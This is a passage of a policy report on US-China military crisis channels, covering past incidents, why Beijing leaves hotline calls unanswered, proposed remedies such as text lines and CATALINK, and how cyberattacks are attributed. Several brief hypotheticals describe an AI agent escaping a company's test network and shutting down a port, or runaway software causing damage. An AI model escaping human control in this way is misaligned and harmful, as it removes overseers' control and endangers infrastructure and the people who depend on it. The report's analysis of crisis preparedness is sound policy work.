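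Even so, Washington judged Chinese intent correctly. The White House asked the CIA whether Beijing was testing a new president, and Wilder's analysts said it was not. American crews had already reported Wang for flying dangerously close, and he had once held up his email address for them to read. Blair told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilot had not been acting on orders, because there were no other signs of a planned operation. The analysts also noticed that Chinese censors were deleting calls to attack American diplomatic missions.

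Much of this evidence exists because the EP-3's crew happened to survive. Osborn says that the second Chinese fighter asked for permission to fire on the damaged plane and that its controllers refused. He thinks that if his crew had died, Americans might have concluded that China had shot the plane down. Washington would have had a missing aircraft, no witnesses of its own and no response from the Chinese foreign ministry.

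The Chinese government blamed the EP-3, saying it had suddenly veered into the fighter. Prueher, a former naval pilot, told Zhou that a slow plane could not overtake a fast one. The Congressional Research Service also concluded that Wang had apparently made a fatal mistake while trying to impress or intimidate the American crew. After two days of argument, Prueher took the advice of Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar, and stopped discussing who was at fault.

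Letters and meetings ended the crisis. On 4 April Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote to Qian Qichen, a vice premier, through the Chinese ambassador in Washington, and the Congressional Research Service calls this the apparent turning point. Prueher also sent word through two men close to Jiang, whom he had met for tea long before, in case the foreign ministry was not relaying his views accurately. Prueher wrote twice in the final text, *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (2001), dated 11 April, that the Americans were "very sorry", once for the loss of the pilot and once about the landing. Tang took the letter as an apology and wore a dark suit to receive it. American officials maintained that they had not apologised.

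The two sides also disagree about who was in charge in Beijing. Jiang left for Latin America on 4 April, and Johnson says the process virtually stopped until Jiang came back, around 9 April. Tang writes that Jiang had put Hu Jintao in charge before leaving. Jiang's schedule supports Tang's account, since it did not have him due home until 17 April, six days after the letter. Officials in Beijing must have been able to finish the negotiation while Jiang was away, even if he approved the result from abroad.

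### The underwater drone, 2016

On 15 December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone near its mother ship, the *Bowditch*, off the Philippines. The Americans radioed to ask for it back. According to Freeman and McFarland, the Chinese crew acknowledged the messages and then ignored them. The Defense Telephone Link, which by then had video and a written procedure for crises, seems to have gone unused. China returned the drone five days later.

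No one was hurt, and the identity of the ship that took the drone was clear because the *Bowditch* was close enough to contact it by radio. It was unclear whether the ship's captain had acted on orders, and the crew's radio acknowledgement confirmed only that they had received the message.

### General Milley's calls, 2020–21

General Mark Milley spoke to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, about President Trump's intentions towards China on 30 October 2020, four days before the American presidential election. He called Li again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol, to say that the American government was stable. Later that year, Milley told a Senate committee that intelligence had shown the Chinese were worried about an attack. He also said that the Pentagon's civilian leaders had known about both calls.

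Good relations cannot explain why Li took the calls. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes relations in the second half of 2020 as being in free fall. In 2001, the ambassador's calls went unanswered even though he and his wife had been on warm terms with Jiang. Better equipment cannot explain Li's response either, since the Defense Telephone Link had been available in 2016.

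The difference lay in what each side needed from the conversation. In October 2020 there had been no incident. Chinese officers feared an American attack, and only the Americans could tell them whether one was coming. Li could listen without admitting anything or accepting an apology. Milley also knew what to talk about, because participants in Track 2 talks, the unofficial meetings of experts and retired officials, had told the Pentagon about Chinese fears. In the earlier cases the Americans needed something from China. They wanted a hearing for their explanation in 1999, the return of their crew in 2001 and the return of their drone in 2016. Answering would also have required Chinese officials to take a position on an incident that had already happened.

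This rests on a single success, and the evidence comes mostly from the American side. Li's willingness to talk does not prove that he believed Milley, or that the PLA would have done anything dangerous without the call. Still, the contrast is discouraging for AI-enabled incidents. After a cyberattack or a drone accident, the damage is done and the first call is about who is to blame, as it was after Belgrade and Hainan. Beijing would have more reason to answer if it feared that American retaliation was coming.

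## The suspension of military contacts in 2022 and the restoration since

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022. No American politician of her rank had visited Taiwan in 25 years, and Beijing, which claims the island as part of China, had warned against the trip for weeks. On 4 August the PLA began several days of live-fire exercises around Taiwan and fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea, some of which flew over the island. The next day China's foreign ministry announced eight measures against the United States.

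### What China cancelled

Three of the measures were military. China cancelled a planned call between theatre commanders (the officers who command all of a country's forces in one region), the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (a regular meeting of defence officials), and the meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The other five suspended cooperation on the return of illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, cross-border crime, drugs and climate change.

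The announcement did not mention the Defense Telephone Link, the presidential link, the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group or the two memoranda of 2014. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said the same day that not all channels between military leaders had closed. Some of the channels China cancelled had seen little recent use. The policy talks were last held in September 2021, and the maritime officers had last met that December. The theatre commanders had never held a call, although Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the Pacific, had been asking for one since 2021.

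The hotline that China had left in place did not help much, because a line that was not formally suspended could still go unanswered. Politico reported on 5 August that senior Chinese officers had not returned several calls that week from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley. Austin had met China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Singapore in June, and Milley had spoken on 7 July to Li Zuocheng, the general who had taken his calls in 2020 and 2021. Asked about the unanswered calls, the Chinese defence ministry replied that communication required sincerity.

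Diplomats kept meeting, and President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping talked for about three hours in Bali on 14 November. Austin and Wei met in Cambodia eight days later, but the two countries' defence ministers did not have another substantive conversation for almost 17 months.

### The balloon of February 2023

In late January 2023 a Chinese high-altitude balloon drifted over Alaska, Canada and then the continental United States. Washington called it a surveillance balloon. On 3 February Beijing expressed regret and said it was a civilian airship used mainly for weather research and that the wind had blown it off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing, and on 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina.

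Austin asked for a secure call with Wei immediately afterwards, and China declined, according to the Pentagon's spokesman, Pat Ryder. The Chinese defence ministry said that by using force the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries. The Pentagon at least knew this time that its request had been received, whereas in August it had been left waiting for an answer.

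Nobody doubted that the balloon was Chinese, so any error would have been about intent. The Washington Post reported later that month that American trackers had followed the balloon from its launch on Hainan, and that officials were considering whether unusual winds had pushed it towards the American mainland. Biden said in June that Xi had not known where it was. If both accounts are right, Washington was correct that the balloon was a spying device and Beijing was correct that it had strayed.

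It is unclear whether a call would have settled this. China had already given its explanation in public, and American officials did not believe the part about weather research. China's refusal to take the call mainly stopped the United States, which had used force, from explaining itself privately, as a similar refusal had after the Belgrade bombing. But the balloon drifted for a week, which gave diplomats time to talk, and the State Department raised it with the Chinese embassy three days before it was shot down.

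### Singapore and the risky intercepts

The Pentagon next proposed a meeting between Austin and Li Shangfu, Wei's successor, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security forum in Singapore. China refused. Beijing objected to the sanctions that the United States had imposed on Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, though the Pentagon maintained that they did not prevent a meeting. The two ministers shook hands at dinner on 2 June 2023 but had no substantive exchange. The next day, a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of the American destroyer *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait at about 150 yards, and the American ship slowed to avoid a collision.

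A senior American defence official said in May 2023 that since 2021 China had rejected or ignored more than a dozen requests for talks between senior leaders and nearly ten requests for working-level meetings.

In its 2023 report on China's military, the Pentagon counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The total was nearly 300 including intercepts of allied and partner aircraft. In December 2022 a Chinese fighter flew within 20 feet of the nose of an American reconnaissance plane, and in October 2023 another came within ten feet of a B-52 bomber at night.

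The Pentagon decides what belongs in this count, and China replies that American aircraft create the danger by flying near its coast. The count also begins almost a year before Pelosi's visit, so the suspension cannot explain the whole rise. But the suspension did remove the meetings where naval and air officers might have reviewed these encounters one by one, during the two years when the encounters were most frequent.

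### The return of contacts, 2023–24

Li Shangfu disappeared from public view in August 2023, and Beijing dismissed him in October. A few days later a Pentagon official, Xanthi Carras, attended the Xiangshan Forum, China's own security conference in Beijing. On 15 November Biden and Xi met at an estate in Woodside, California, and agreed to resume high-level military communication, along with all three of the military contacts that China had cancelled. The meetings then returned over about ten months:

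- On 21 December 2023 General Charles Q. Brown, Milley's successor, spoke by video to General Liu Zhenli, the chief of China's joint staff. It was the first call between the military chiefs since July 2022.
- The Defense Policy Coordination Talks took place at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024, with Michael Chase leading the American side and Major General Song Yanchao the Chinese.
- The maritime officers met in Hawaii in early April.
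- Austin and the new defence minister, Dong Jun, spoke by video on 16 April. Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, described the call as one of many such conversations at the time. The ministers met in person in Singapore at the end of May.
- On 29 August Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met General Zhang Youxia in Beijing. Zhang was a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission and so outranked the defence minister.
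- On 10 September Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor, held the first call between theatre commanders, with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command.

Wu's command covers the South China Sea. Taiwan falls under the Eastern Theater Command, and Paparo would most need to reach its commander in a crisis over the island. A conversation between the two commanders took longer to arrange.

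American officials said that dangerous intercepts of their aircraft became rarer after Woodside. The resumed military meetings may have helped, but Xi had also just decided that he wanted a calmer relationship. Either could account for the change, since PLA pilots with orders to keep their distance would do so whether or not the two militaries were meeting.

In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin at a gathering of defence ministers in Laos, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The refusal was the first breakdown in the talks for a year, as Robertson (2024) noted in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. The two militaries still held their annual maritime conference that month. The American side would certainly notice the refusal, but it was a narrower response than in 2022, when Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings and then refused the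 ministers' calls as well.

### From Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen

The second Trump administration kept most of these contacts. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, first spoke to Dong by video in September 2025 and met him in Malaysia on 31 October, the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Hegseth then announced that he and Dong had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems. He did not explain what these would add to the Defense Telephone Link, the working group and the maritime meetings, all of which already existed on paper. Defense officials held another round of policy talks in December.

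That same month Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion, several times the value of the sales that had led Beijing to decline a meeting with Austin a year earlier. Beijing imposed sanctions on American defence companies, and the PLA held large exercises around the island. The maritime officers still met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026. This is some evidence that the working-level meetings are harder to disrupt than they were in 2022, although arms sales are a more familiar source of friction than a visit by the Speaker of the House.

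Trump had met Xi at a summit in Beijing that May, and Chinese officials have since presented military meetings as a way to carry out what the two presidents agreed. In July Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, told guests at the Chinese embassy in Washington that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years." Robson, reporting in *Stars and Stripes*, also quotes him crediting Hegseth with repairing a "once broken" channel. Smith was speaking at a party for the PLA's anniversary, and most of the repairs he described dated from before Hegseth took office. Still, the calendar for the rest of the year supports his general claim.

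In late summer General Yang Zhibin, the head of the Eastern Theater Command, led a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Victoria, Canada. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) mentions only that the delegation met American representatives. *中美战区司令会晤对台湾释放清晰信号 管控风险与摸底试探* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal 中华网, describes a closed-door meeting between Yang and Paparo. If that is correct, the two officers who would command the opposing forces in a war over Taiwan have now met.

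The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Carras, now the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. They discussed "additional channels" for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly, according to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Washington calls the meeting annual, but by China's count it was the fourth since the group began in 2020.

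The maritime officers met again from 18 to 20 November, in Shanghai. Global Times reports that they reviewed how both sides had applied the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Trump was attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

Officials scheduled each of these contacts in advance, agreed on the subject and prepared what they would say. The calls that failed in August 2022 and February 2023 were urgent, so the scheduled contacts are only indirect evidence that the next urgent call will go better.

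### The unsigned memorandum

The most concrete plan for urgent communication is a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, which the two governments do not yet appear to have signed. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, people familiar with the talks said the two sides were discussing better communication channels, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). After the visit, on 26 September, China announced that the two militaries would sign the memorandum "as soon as possible".

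Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) places this promise after the eight numbered results of the visit, in a closing paragraph that also covers the search for the remains of missing American servicemen. The separate memorandum on a channel for AI incidents is one of the eight, but the announcement gives only its subject, not its terms. The memorandum could usefully fill the gaps in the Defense Telephone Link's crisis annex, above all by setting a short deadline for an answer.

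By 20 November there was still no public sign that the memorandum had been signed. Neither the American account of the November working group nor the description of the meeting that Chen Xi, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, gave on 13 November mentions it. At a three-way summit with Trump and the Russian president in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping was still calling for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms to be set up.

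Part of the delay may come from Washington. Церковный (2026) attributes the slow progress to disagreements inside the Trump administration and adds that negotiators had hoped for an agreement in time for Shenzhen. The article, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, is a second-hand account in Russian of *South China Morning Post* reporting based on anonymous sources. It is still a useful corrective, since Americans usually describe Beijing as the reluctant party.

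A ministerial visit to China also remained only a prospect. In mid-November a reporter asked Chen about claims that the American defence secretary and the commander in the Pacific might soon travel there. Chen neither confirmed nor denied them, saying that the two defence establishments "have maintained coordination on dialogues at different levels", as quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Hegseth's position had looked uncertain in August, when several sources claimed that Trump was losing patience with him over the stalled war with Iran, according to The Star's *Claims Hegseth ‘on verge of losing job’ raise questions* (2026).

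### The officers who disappeared

Many of the Chinese officers who dealt with Americans in these years have since been convicted or placed under investigation. Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) reports that Wei Fenghe, who met Austin in Cambodia, and Li Shangfu, who shook his hand in Singapore, have both received suspended death sentences. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the generals who had spoken to Sullivan and Brown. According to Morris, M’Ba and Ho (2026), in *PLA Watch #27*, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee in October 2026 formally confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. Morris and colleagues read the promotion as a sign of how highly Xi values loyalty and discipline.

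The removals have probably harmed contacts at the top more than those lower down. After Li Shangfu's dismissal, China had no defence minister for two months, and Austin did not speak to one until the following April. No Chinese minister attended the Singapore forum in 2026, for the second year running. Beijing sent a former ambassador and a major general who teaches at its National Defense University, so Hegseth, who spoke at the forum, had no counterpart to meet. Beijing has not said that the purge was the reason.

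The scheduled meetings continued, and the working group met within days of the October expulsions. Its Chinese leader, a senior colonel, ranked below the generals Xi was removing and was too junior to tell an American president in an emergency whether China had ordered an attack. The officers with that authority keep changing. On the American side, Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025. If a drone or software caused a crisis now, the officials trying to reach each other might never have spoken before.

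### Where each channel stood

| Channel | July 2022 | Mid-2023 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents | Spoke by telephone on 28 July | No conversation since Bali in November 2022 | Met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen during the year |
| Defence ministers, in person or over the Defense Telephone Link | Met in Singapore in June | Link never formally suspended; China refused a call in February and a meeting in June | Contact restored in April 2024; a visit to China reported as possible |
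| Military chiefs | Spoke on 7 July | No calls | Restored in December 2023; the Chinese general on that call is under investigation |
| Theatre commanders | Call planned, none yet held | Cancelled | First call in September 2024; Eastern Theater Command delegation met Americans in Canada in 2026 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Last held in September 2021 | Cancelled | Restored in January 2024; a further round in December 2025 |
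| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Last meeting in December 2021 | Meetings cancelled | Met in May and November 2026 |
| Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group | In existence since 2020 | Not on China's list of cancellations | Fourth meeting on 2–3 November 2026 |
| Memorandum on crisis communication and prevention | Did not exist | Did not exist | Promised in September 2026; no public sign of a signature |

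## Why Beijing often leaves crisis calls unanswered

Pacific Forum (2022) describes the Defense Telephone Link as in regular use, though only for routine business, so faulty equipment does not explain China's refusals. That description leaves out Milley's call in 2020. The written procedure also explains little, because it lets either side ask for a call without notice in a crisis. Scholars in both countries have offered at least five other explanations, which lead to different expectations about an AI incident that neither government wanted. Chinese leaders have said little about why they refused particular calls, so the scholars rely mostly on Chinese academic writing, short statements by spokesmen and the pattern of the calls.

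### Seatbelts for speeders

Freeman and McFarland took their title from the idea that a hotline protects the side that behaves dangerously. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. With a reliable hotline, the two governments could contain a collision quickly, which would make patrols less risky for Washington and might lead it to order more. Beijing has the same objection to rules of conduct, since a rule about passing a Chinese warship safely implies that the American ship has a right to be there.

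Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, says China's leaders fear that effective hotlines "could actually embolden perceived American military provocations". Jake Rinaldi quotes him in *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, a 2024 China Brief survey of Chinese writing on the subject. According to Fortune (2023), Chinese leaders suspect Americans want a hotline so they can talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation.

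This explanation fits the Hainan collision and the seizure of the underwater drone, which both arose from American surveillance near China. It fits the balloon incident poorly, because the balloon was Chinese and was flying over the United States. It also does not fit the Belgrade bombing, unless Beijing wants the line to be unreliable whatever the call is about.

Chinese and Indian battalion and brigade commanders have at least six hotlines for dealing with small clashes along their shared border. Both armies patrol there, so a working hotline protects Chinese soldiers as well as Indian ones. China has no comparable routine patrols off the American coast, so Beijing may think a line to Washington would mostly protect American crews.

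*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) describes a scenario in which an American autonomous craft malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. American officers want to tell the PLA that its movements are unintended. Beijing would have its usual reason not to answer, since accepting the explanation would make it safer for Washington to send the next swarm. That reason would not apply if an AI agent escaped from a company's test network and shut down a port, because Beijing would have no patrol to discourage.

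### Silence as leverage

Wang Xue, a researcher at Nanjing University, writes that China "deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to demonstrate resolve". Wang thinks this pressure helps prevent accidental escalation, while American officials believe that silence makes escalation more likely. Hu Bo, who directs a centre for maritime strategy at Peking University, argues that major powers in a crisis always want both to prevent incidents and to limit the adversary "at the lowest cost". Freeman and McFarland connect such views to a Chinese military concept called "effective control", under which a government may escalate to shape a crisis to its advantage.

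The refusals of 2022 and 2023 support this explanation, because the Chinese defence ministry publicly gave political reasons for them. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, told senators in February 2023 that Beijing opened and shut channels to show pleasure or displeasure, according to a report carried by the Nepali news site Setopati. The Hainan case is less clear. China Brief treats the delay as deliberate, but Beijing had received five conflicting reports from the island, and confusion probably caused some of the silence. American officials waiting for an answer could not tell whether the silence was deliberate.

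Beijing can use silence as leverage when the caller wants something. If an American AI system damaged a Chinese hospital, Beijing could hold out for an apology, as it did in 2001. But if a Chinese system caused the damage by accident, Beijing would gain little by waiting, and Washington might take the silence as an admission of guilt.

Rinaldi also concludes from the record that Beijing answers when it fears escalation and stays silent when it sees no immediate threat. Li Zuocheng's willingness to talk to Milley in 2020 fits this well. This pattern is worrying for AI incidents because the danger might come entirely from an American suspicion that Beijing knows nothing about. Chinese officials would feel safe and ignore the call, which would strengthen the suspicion. Washington could say in its request that it was considering a military response, but Beijing might take that as a threat.

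### Waiting for permission

In the Chinese system, orders travel down more easily than information travels up. Freeman and McFarland write that junior officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk being accused of serving foreign interests. Even the defence minister, the US defence secretary's counterpart, may be unable to decide much. China Brief noted in 2024 that the minister, Dong Jun, was not a member of the Central Military Commission.

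The routing of incoming messages adds to the delay. Zhao says in an interview (Mishra 2024, *China*) that a message on a defence hotline reportedly goes first to a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. That office decides which military body should receive the message, and that body may then need instructions from the leadership before it can reply.

All this helps explain the ambassador's long wait in 2001 and perhaps part of Clinton's week-long wait in 1999. It explains less about February 2023, when China responded to Austin's request by declining it, so someone had the authority to refuse.

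China's leaders can also relax the restriction when they choose. PLA officers on the Indian border talk to their counterparts directly. Zhao mentions another exception, in which an American military space centre sends satellite collision warnings to its Chinese counterparts without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. Each channel deals with a narrow subject that the leadership has approved in advance.

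If officials are silent because they lack permission to speak, a call about an AI incident that Beijing did not want would probably go unanswered at first, even if Beijing had every reason to cooperate. The officers who receive the call would know nothing about a private company's runaway software. The company's engineers might understand the problem but would have no authority to talk to the Pentagon. The leadership would want to hear from both before replying, and the software could go on causing damage in the meantime.

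### The weaker side

Hu argues that China cannot be as open in a crisis as the United States because it is militarily weaker, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union were balanced. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University makes a related argument about nuclear weapons, writing that Beijing "prioritizes building its retaliatory capability over reassurance and risk reduction" and maintains a high level of secrecy. Secrecy can benefit a weaker state because a stronger opponent may act more cautiously if it does not know how the weaker state would react, or with what forces.

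Being the weaker side is a poor explanation for refusing a crisis call. The Soviet Union agreed to a hotline with Washington in 1963, when the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads. China has ignored calls on its hotline with the Philippines, according to China Brief, though it is far stronger than the Philippines.

The need to protect military secrets may better explain what Chinese officials would withhold during a call than why they leave calls unanswered. After an accident with a PLA drone, they might quickly deny that anyone had ordered an attack but refuse to send the flight data that would support the denial, because the data could also reveal how the drone worked. They would have less military reason to withhold the logs of a civilian company's AI agent.

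### The political cause first

Reports emerged in 2021 that Austin wanted to speak with General Xu Qiliang, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Tan Kefei, a spokesman for the Chinese defence ministry, responded that the Americans should not ask for a hotline when their country "keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific" (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). In this view, the United States is creating the danger that a hotline is meant to manage.

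Chinese officials want Washington to first address what they see as the underlying problem, its failure to respect China's political system and core interests, above all over Taiwan. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of the PLA's National Defense University write that crisis communication measures cannot address "the deeper or more fundamental contradictions between both sides". In October 2026, China's defence ministry used milder language, offering to improve military ties "on the basis of respect, fairness and reciprocity", as quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese military to work with U.S. side to strengthen cooperation, manage differences* (2026).

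Beijing's complaint has some force. Washington says its patrols are lawful, but lawful patrols can still lead to collisions. Zhao thinks disagreement over what counts as risky military behaviour is a major reason China is reluctant to accept specific measures. But the two governments are unlikely to settle their dispute over Taiwan before the next accident, and they will need to talk when it happens.

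Political quarrels have often determined whether Beijing keeps a line open. It set up a hotline with Taiwan's government in 2015 and suspended it the next year, after Tsai Ing-wen, who was less friendly to Beijing, became Taiwan's president. Milley's call in 2020 is again an exception, because Li took it when relations with Washington were very poor.

Washington has also cut contacts to express displeasure. George H. W. Bush suspended military exchanges after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, and Donald Rumsfeld cut back most of them after the Hainan collision. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific, because of China's military construction in the South China Sea. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, also describes Blinken's decision not to travel to Beijing during the balloon dispute, which removed a chance to talk in the middle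 of a crisis. These decisions affected visits and exercises rather than urgent calls, but there is little public evidence of Beijing making an urgent call that Washington could have refused.

If Beijing's decision to answer depends on politics, it might take a call about an AI accident when relations are calm but refuse the same call a week after a US arms sale to Taiwan. Many in China also have a grievance about AI itself. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a social media account, linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, that warned safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

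Beijing also appears to see AI accidents as a danger to China. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, point out that Xi Jinping has spoken of "technological loss of control" and called for warning and emergency systems. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Elmgren and Koh argue that because each government needs a channel for its own protection, neither has reason to demand concessions for joining one.

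### Four proposed remedies

A text-only line would help most with Chinese officials' need for permission to respond. A text would reach them before they had agreed to talk, and they could show it to their superiors and agree on an answer without anyone speaking for China in real time. Christian Ruhl also proposes a way to acknowledge a message without replying to it, and says text lines are easier to protect from damage in a war.

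An acknowledgement may not achieve much by itself, as the Americans found in 2016 when they radioed for their underwater drone. It would be more useful after a cyberattack by a runaway AI agent, because the American message could include the addresses of the computers involved and the Chinese authorities could start looking for the agent before they replied. But a text line would not change Beijing's view of American patrols or stop it from using silence as leverage, and Chinese leaders could forbid the acknowledgement too.

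Freeman and McFarland suggest a permanent, nonpartisan coordinator attached to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. The coordinator would stay in place when the presidency changed hands, so Chinese officials would have a familiar person to contact and would not have to work out whom to trust after each American election. Quiet conversations with a civil servant might also attract less political attention than a call between ministers.

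Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, set a partial precedent with the private channel they began in May 2023. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace interviewed 33 former Biden officials for its study of the period and credits the renewed contacts with improving crisis management, although the interviewees were judging their own work. Sullivan could speak for Biden but left office with him. A permanent official would stay longer but probably have less access to the president. Beijing would also have to appoint a counterpart who is allowed to answer, and the US cannot guarantee that by appointing its own official.

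Freeman and McFarland also recommend regular, low-profile meetings between designated officials. Washington and Beijing held such talks from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, although neither government recognised the other. The talks were reportedly little more than organised shouting matches, but they continued even when the two countries were close to war.

**Track 2 channels** avoid the permission problem because their participants do not speak for their governments. The US–China Military-to-Military Initiative, for example, brings together retired four-star generals and admirals from both sides. Participants can keep talking after Beijing cancels official meetings and can discuss the political grievances that Chinese officials want to address first.

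The Track 2 warning that led to Milley's call in 2020 came before anything had happened. During a fast AI incident, a Track 2 contact such as a retired admiral could not quickly find out whether the PLA was responsible or promise that it would stop. Such contacts are more useful before an incident, when experts can explain how accidents might happen and learn whom their governments should call. Three American specialists, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, travelled to China in the spring of 2026 for talks on AI systems escaping human control, which they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). Washington has meanwhile weakened some institutions that support such work. Freeman and McFarland mention the Wilson Center and the US Institute of Peace, where they both worked before it closed.

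The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is leading the design of a new crisis line called CATALINK. A leader would type a message on a simple device called the Puck, and a second component, the Broker, would choose its route. If ordinary networks failed, the message could travel over a global mesh network, in which many stations relay messages on different frequencies so that no single cable or satellite is essential.

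The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* explains that governments would exchange encryption keys in person before messaging each other. Each government would build its own equipment from a public design, using suppliers it trusts. These precautions would make it harder for spies to read the messages or for anyone to use AI to impersonate a leader. CATALINK allows messages among several governments, but it could also be used by just two. That option matters because China, according to Zhao, prefers private, bilateral channels for serious exchanges.

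The Swiss and German foreign ministries support the CATALINK project, but the Institute for Security and Technology was still appealing for state supporters in May (*The CATALINK Brief*, 2026). CATALINK addresses distrust of the equipment and the risk that a line will fail in wartime. Neither problem seems to have caused the failed calls between Washington and Beijing, and each government would still be free to decide whether to answer.

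None of the four proposals would by itself give a Chinese duty officer permission to reply. The Indian border lines and the satellite warnings suggest that Beijing can grant that permission in advance on a narrow subject. Hu calls for a direct line between Chinese and American theatre commanders, and Zhao notes that this could bypass the central party bureaucracy. China Brief suggests involving the PLA's political commissars, the party officers who share authority with its commanders. An officer with a commissar beside him might worry less that his superiors would call him disloyal for answering.

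## Cyberattacks: how the attacker is identified and how AI weakens the clues

Even if a Chinese duty officer is allowed to answer an American call about a cyberattack, much will depend on what American analysts concluded beforehand. They have to work out who was responsible from the traces the intruder left.

### From a machine to a government

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide this work into three levels, though investigators often move back and forth between them.

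At the technical level, analysts find out how the intruder got in and what it did. They usually start from a known warning sign, such as a computer contacting an internet address that attackers have used before. Then they examine the servers that sent the intruder's commands, the software left behind, the language settings in that software and the hours when the intruder was active. Hackers reuse servers and code to save effort, so these traces can connect a new break-in to an older one. Much of the most convincing public evidence has come from hackers' mistakes.

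At the operational level, analysts combine the traces with other information to work out what kind of group was responsible. One clue is how much preparation the attack needed. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, required exact knowledge of the plant's equipment and a set of similar centrifuges to practise on. Few governments, and probably no criminal gangs, could have managed that.

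At the strategic level, senior officials decide which government, if any, ordered the attack and why. The damage helps somewhat, since saboteurs want to cause harm and spies want to avoid notice. But a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt to do more damage, or an accident by a spy exploring the network.

The conclusions become less certain at each level. A log file can show which server an intruder used, but it rarely shows who wanted the break-in or why. Governments therefore need other intelligence for the last step. When hackers stole data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities in the late 1990s, American investigators drew on intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead pictures of suspect buildings for signs of recently installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the thefts to the Russian government with reasonable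 certainty.

One careless person can also lead investigators from a machine to a government. In 2014 a researcher at the American security company CrowdStrike noticed the same online nickname in a series of break-ins. Registration records linked the nickname to a man whose online photo album included pictures of his office. The researcher matched the building to the headquarters of a PLA unit in Shanghai. A few weeks earlier, American prosecutors had charged five officers of another PLA unit with hacking companies in Pennsylvania. The servers that controlled their software were active on weekdays during Shanghai office hours, except at lunchtime. Rid and Buchanan warn that such schedules are easy to fake, although investigators often use them to support a theory they already hold.

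### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998 somebody broke into at least 11 American military computer systems at bases from Maryland to Okinawa. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it "the most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had seen. The investigation became known as Solar Sunrise.

The National Security Archive (2023) explains why suspicion fell on Iraq. Saddam Hussein had been obstructing UN weapons inspectors, and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. Investigators traced some of the traffic to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The intruders had entered unclassified systems that handled logistics, administration and accounting. The military needed these systems to move its forces, which made them good targets for Iraq if it wanted to slow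 the deployment.

Before investigators knew who was responsible, Hamre warned President Clinton that a real cyberwar might be starting and that Iraq might be behind it, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. Washington even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, according to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020).

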